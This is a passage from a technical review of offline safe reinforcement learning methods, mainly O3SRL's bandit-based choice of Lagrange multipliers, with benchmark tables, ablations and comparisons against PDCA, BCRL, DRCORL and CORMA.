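4. Adjust the probability of the value just used.

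The default learner is TD3+BC, which trains a policy to maximise a critic's predictions while imitating the recorded actions. Over an infinitely long episode, the discounted sum of (1 − γ)κ is κ, so the discounted sum of the relabelled rewards is the usual Lagrangian.

Step 4 uses EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options when only the chosen option's result is visible. EXP3 multiplies the probability P of the λ just used by exp(−ηV/P), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. V is an estimate of the policy's total penalised reward, and η is 0.002. At P = 0.2, a V of 20 lowers the probability by 18% before rescaling, and a V of −20 raises it by 22%. If the policy is over the limit, V is lowest for the largest λ, so the probabilities shift towards heavier penalties, and they shift towards lighter ones if the policy is under the limit.

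Chemingui and colleagues count two calls to an offline learner and four separate policy evaluations in each round of Le and colleagues' 2019 algorithm. O3SRL calls the learner once and needs no separate evaluation. It still needs V, which would most naturally come from the learner's own critic, and any errors in that critic would affect the choice of λ.

The conversion of the cost limit is also loose. With κ = 5 and γ = 0.99, the formula allows a cost of 0.05 per step, which adds up to 15 over CarCircle's 300 steps. O3SRL's measured cost there was about 0.55, so an accurate conversion does not explain its safety.

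### What the guarantee covers

Chemingui and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies and multipliers from training is close to an equilibrium, where changing either one alone would gain at most ε. Up to constant factors,

ε = ε_offline + √(K/T) + 1/K,

where ε_offline is the base learner's error, K is the number of λ values and T is the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy for each penalised reward, that V is unbiased, and that some policy has a cost below the limit.

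With the constants from the proof, the last two terms are H√(2K ln K / T) and H/K, where H = 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The default settings are T = 10,000 rounds and K = 5 values, so the terms are about 4 and 20. Together they allow an error of about 24 in the penalised reward, nearly five times the cost limit of 5. The theorem therefore does little to explain why O3SRL works in practice, even ignoring the ten gradient steps per round and the use of the last iterate.

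Restricting λ to values between 0 and some maximum C leaves the solution unchanged, as Chemingui and colleagues argue, but only if C is at least as large as the λ that solves the problem. In the earlier example with cautious, balanced and risky policies, if C were 0.1, the risky policy would have the highest score at every permitted λ.

### Results at a limit of 5

Each cell gives normalised reward and then normalised cost, averaged over three seeds.

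| Task | BEAR-Lag | BC-Safe | CDT | FISOR | O3SRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.53 / 18.60 | 0.16 / 4.50 | 0.27 / 2.57 | 0.09 / 1.28 | 0.25 / 0.00 |
| CarRun | 0.25 / 30.17 | 0.92 / 0.26 | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.02 |
| DroneRun | −0.21 / 14.85 | 0.41 / 1.62 | 0.58 / 0.07 | 0.31 / 2.52 | 0.32 / 0.68 |
| AntRun | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.56 / 1.15 | 0.70 / 1.66 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.33 / 0.14 |
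| BallCircle | 0.85 / 10.92 | 0.45 / 1.21 | 0.61 / 2.03 | 0.32 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.06 |
| CarCircle | 0.73 / 7.39 | 0.31 / 1.57 | 0.71 / 1.58 | 0.37 / 0.00 | 0.66 / 0.11 |
| DroneCircle | 0.84 / 15.40 | 0.50 / 1.22 | 0.55 / 1.14 | 0.48 / 0.17 | 0.49 / 0.23 |
| AntCircle | 0.67 / 19.00 | 0.40 / 4.72 | 0.45 / 6.59 | 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.00 |

BEAR-Lag met the limit only on AntRun, where it earned almost no reward. O3SRL was safe on average throughout, but it did not always earn the best available reward. On CarCircle, for example, CPQ earned 0.71 with zero cost.

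The averages also obscure a violation of the cost limit. O3SRL's mean cost on DroneRun is 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three seeds. Since costs can't be negative, these figures are possible only if two policies had zero cost and the third had a cost of about 2.04, roughly twice the limit.

With a cost limit of 10, O3SRL's average cost was below the limit on six of seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The exception was PointCircle1, where its normalized cost was 1.31 (1 is the limit).

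### Changing one part of O3SRL

In the most direct test, Chemingui and colleagues trained on DroneCircle with each of the five values of λ in turn, keeping λ fixed throughout each run instead of updating it.

| λ | Limit of 5 | Limit of 20 | Limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.90 / 18.18 | 0.90 / 4.54 | 0.90 / 2.27 |
| Second value | 0.86 / 16.52 | 0.87 / 4.33 | 0.87 / 2.21 |
| Third value | 0.55 / 2.47 | 0.75 / 2.80 | 0.82 / 1.88 |
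| Fourth value | 0.47 / 0.00 | 0.49 / 0.04 | 0.52 / 0.08 |
| Largest value | 0.39 / 0.00 | 0.40 / 0.00 | 0.42 / 0.00 |
| Chosen by O3SRL | 0.49 / 0.23 | 0.53 / 0.36 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Episode cost falls from about 91 with no penalty to at most about 3 with the fourth value. An offline learner can therefore respond strongly to a penalty on cost, even without a separate cost critic or updating λ. But picking the right fixed value requires a simulator. O3SRL earned more reward than the best safe fixed value, by 0.02 at a cost limit of 5, 0.04 at 20 and 0.13 at 40.

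Some of this gain comes from a formula rather than feedback during training. For looser limits, O3SRL moves its middle values of λ closer to zero by scaling them by (5/κ)^0.3, where κ is the cost limit. At a limit of 40, they are about half as large as at a limit of 5. When Chemingui and colleagues spaced the values evenly instead, the reward on DroneCircle stayed at 0.45 or 0.46 and the cost at zero for all three limits. On BallRun, the reward was 0.25 and the cost zero at every limit. If the updates had responded to costs below the limit, λ should have fallen and the reward risen. On these two tasks, the limit seems to have influenced the policy mainly through the formula.

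The number of values λ can take matters little. On six tasks, the mean reward was 0.52 with two values and 0.55 with either five or ten, and every average cost was below the limit. Two values may be enough because the critic can't relearn its predictions in ten gradient steps, so it probably learns from an average of recent penalties. For example, drawing λ = 5 a quarter of the time and λ = 0 otherwise gives an average penalty of 1.25.

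The largest permitted λ matters much more. Lowering it from 5 to 2 put five of the eight tasks over the cost limit, with costs of 8.07 on CarCircle and 13.32 on DroneCircle. Raising it to 10 kept all eight within the limit but lowered the mean reward from 0.51 to 0.46. Updating λ every 100 gradient steps instead of every ten also raised the average cost, to 3.72 on DroneRun and 4.87 on DroneCircle, with large differences between seeds.

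Chemingui and colleagues also replaced TD3+BC with IQL (implicit Q-learning), which trains its critics without evaluating actions outside the dataset. On the four Circle tasks, both versions met the limit of 5, and the IQL version earned 0.03 to 0.08 less reward. So O3SRL's safety on these tasks doesn't depend on one base learner, although this comparison didn't test BCQ or BEAR.

On four tasks tested with looser limits of 20 and 40, average costs were between 0.06 and 0.85 of the limit. On BallRun at 40, the average was 0.71 with a standard deviation of 1.24, which again means that one of the three policies had a cost of about twice the limit.

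### What else differs from BEAR-Lag

O3SRL replaces BEAR's closeness constraint and second multiplier with TD3+BC's imitation term. It trains critics on the penalised reward instead of keeping separate critics for reward and cost. It also clips extreme rewards and rescales the rest to at most 0.9 in absolute value, so the same range of λ suits more tasks.

The upper limit on λ may be just as important. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) reports that BEAR-Lag's offline training on BallCircle ended with a λ of about 1,500. SAC-Lag, an online method, needed only about 0.65 for the same task. At λ = 1,500, reward has less than 0.1% of the weight in the objective.

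In Chemingui and colleagues' test on BallCircle, however, BEAR-Lag earned a reward of 0.85 with a cost almost 11 times the limit, which is strange for a policy trained almost entirely to reduce cost. The two figures come from different training runs, so λ may not have been as large in both. If it was, the estimated cost must have been over the limit long enough to raise λ, and a small penalty can't explain the violation. The cost critic may have ranked actions wrongly, or the closeness constraint may have stopped the policy from changing. BCQ-Lag probably fails for a different reason, since its scores suggest that λ stayed small.

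### PDCA: a separate critic for the multiplier

*A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) uses different cost critics for the policy and the multiplier. The policy's critic has to compare actions correctly, while the multiplier's has to predict the total cost accurately, because λ depends on whether that total is above the limit.

The PDCA algorithm sets λ to a fixed maximum B if the predicted cost is over the limit and to zero otherwise. It does this because the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the minimum is at one end of the permitted range. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of response "bang-bang".

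PDCA's guarantee applies to a random mixture of the policies from training. It assumes that the data cover the states and actions of every candidate policy, that the critics can represent those policies' true values, and that another set of functions can represent how often the best policy takes each action relative to the data. Unlike the theory of Le and colleagues, it does not require that the critics can represent every training target.

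Hong and colleagues tested PDCA on DSRL's Bullet data at limits of 10, 20 and 40. Its average cost was below the limit on AntRun (0.93, with a reward of 0.28) but above it on AntCircle, BallCircle, BallRun and CarCircle (2.29 to 3.53). On CarCircle, its reward was 0.22 and its cost was 2.42, which is less reward and more cost than either BCQ-Lag or BEAR-Lag had in DSRL.

These scores average the policies saved every 2,500 iterations, to approximate the mixture in the theorem. The violations therefore can't be due to the last iterate alone, although half-trained policies from early in training may have raised the average. The separate critic was evidently not enough to keep PDCA safe. However, PDCA also differs from BCQ-Lag in its base learner and multiplier rule, so the test doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

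### The case against multipliers

In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) blame the interdependence of the cost critic, the policy and λ, because each must keep adjusting to changes in the others.

Their method, BCRL, avoids this circularity by first learning, without considering reward, the lowest future cost any policy could achieve after each action. It then trains a policy that takes the remaining cost budget as an extra input. Training pairs each recorded action only with budgets large enough to cover its lowest achievable future cost. In the simplest version, a budget δ becomes (δ − c)/γ after a cost of c, so with γ = 0.99 a budget of 5 becomes 4.04 after a cost of 1.

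At DSRL's usual limits, BCRL's average cost is 0.57 in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.67 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.81 in MetaDrive, while BCQ-Lag's is above 2 in all three. BCRL also gets more reward than BCQ-Lag in MetaDrive (0.69 compared with 0.54), but less in the other two suites.

BCRL changes more than the multiplier. It uses IQL, trains its cost critic to learn a different quantity, and lets its policy react to the remaining budget during an episode. Any of these changes could explain the lower costs. BCRL still depends on its cost critic, since an underestimate would let unsafe actions into the training data.

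O3SRL is evidence against the strongest form of Brahmanage and Kumar's argument, because its λ, critics and policy also change together during training. But with evenly spaced values of λ, its results on two tasks hardly depended on the cost limit, as if it had trained with a fixed average penalty. O3SRL's success is therefore stronger evidence for penalising cost than for adjusting the penalty from an estimate.

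*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also drops the multiplier. Its method, DRCORL, works only on improving reward when predicted cost is well below the limit, and only on reducing cost when predicted cost is well above it. In between, it removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other, then averages the two. For example, if the reward gradient is (1, 0) and the gradient for reducing cost is (−1, 1), the result is (0.25, 0.75), which improves both.

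The next table shows the results on four running tasks at a limit of 10. The O3SRL column comes from Chemingui and colleagues' separate test at the same limit.

| Task | BCQ-Lag | BEAR-Lag | DRCORL | O3SRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.99 / 8.40 | −1.01 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.45 / 0.05 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 1.06 / 63.94 | 0.95 / 104.45 | 0.86 / 0.00 | 0.93 / 0.00 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.81 / 14.92 | 0.26 / 124.05 | 0.68 / 0.79 | 0.51 / 0.20 |
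| Walker2dVelocity | 0.80 / 0.07 | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.30 | 0.77 / 0.02 |

DRCORL met the limit on all four, but so did O3SRL with a multiplier. DRCORL also imitates the data with a diffusion model and uses four cost critics. It takes their mean plus two standard deviations as a cautious estimate of cost. This estimate alone could explain much of the difference from BCQ-Lag.

Some of the baseline figures look wrong. BEAR-Lag's two highest scores imply costs of over 1,000 in a 1,000-step episode, which is impossible if each step costs at most 1. On HalfCheetahVelocity, CDT earned a reward of 0.48 with a cost 3.65 times the limit, while in DSRL it earned 1.00 with a cost near zero.

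*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) extends the objection to tasks with several cost limits. They score safety by the largest ratio of cost to limit, so costs of 10 and 30 give a score of 1.5 when both limits are 20. They argue that when each constraint has its own multiplier, the constraints can push the shared policy network in inconsistent directions. But the experiment that motivates their method compares two sequence models without multipliers, so it doesn't test this explanation.

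### Which comparisons isolate a cause

This table ranks the comparisons from the fewest changes to the most, including two from earlier sections.

| Comparison | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| O3SRL with fixed or updated λ | Whether λ is updated | One task |
| O3SRL with other sets of λ values | Multiplier rule | Three seeds per task |
| COptiDICE with a point estimate or an upper bound | Use of the cost estimate | Not a version of BCQ or BEAR |
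| O3SRL with TD3+BC or IQL | Base learner and its critics | Not a version of BCQ or BEAR |
| BCQ-Lag on recorded or OASIS data | Training data | The limit shapes the generated data |
| O3SRL and BEAR-Lag | Learner, critics, multiplier rule, reward scale | No single change to credit |
| PDCA and BCQ-Lag | Learner, critics, multiplier rule, averaging of policies | Results from separate papers |
| BCRL or DRCORL and BCQ-Lag | Multiplier, learner and critics | No version that restores only the multiplier |

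Even without gradual tightening of the limit, the ADRC controller of Zhang and colleagues had fewer violations online than PID. Changing the multiplier rule alone can therefore reduce violations when cost measurements are newly collected, but this result doesn't show that a better rule would help an offline method with a poor cost estimate.

None of these comparisons changes only the cost critic in BCQ-Lag or BEAR-Lag. Running O3SRL with BEAR as its base learner would show whether BEAR itself is the problem. Capping BEAR-Lag's λ at 5 and rescaling its rewards would test the penalty without changing the critics. Guo and colleagues also describe a version of DRCORL with a PID multiplier and list the same PID gains as OSRL. Comparing it with their main version would test the multiplier while keeping the data, critics and diffusion model the same.
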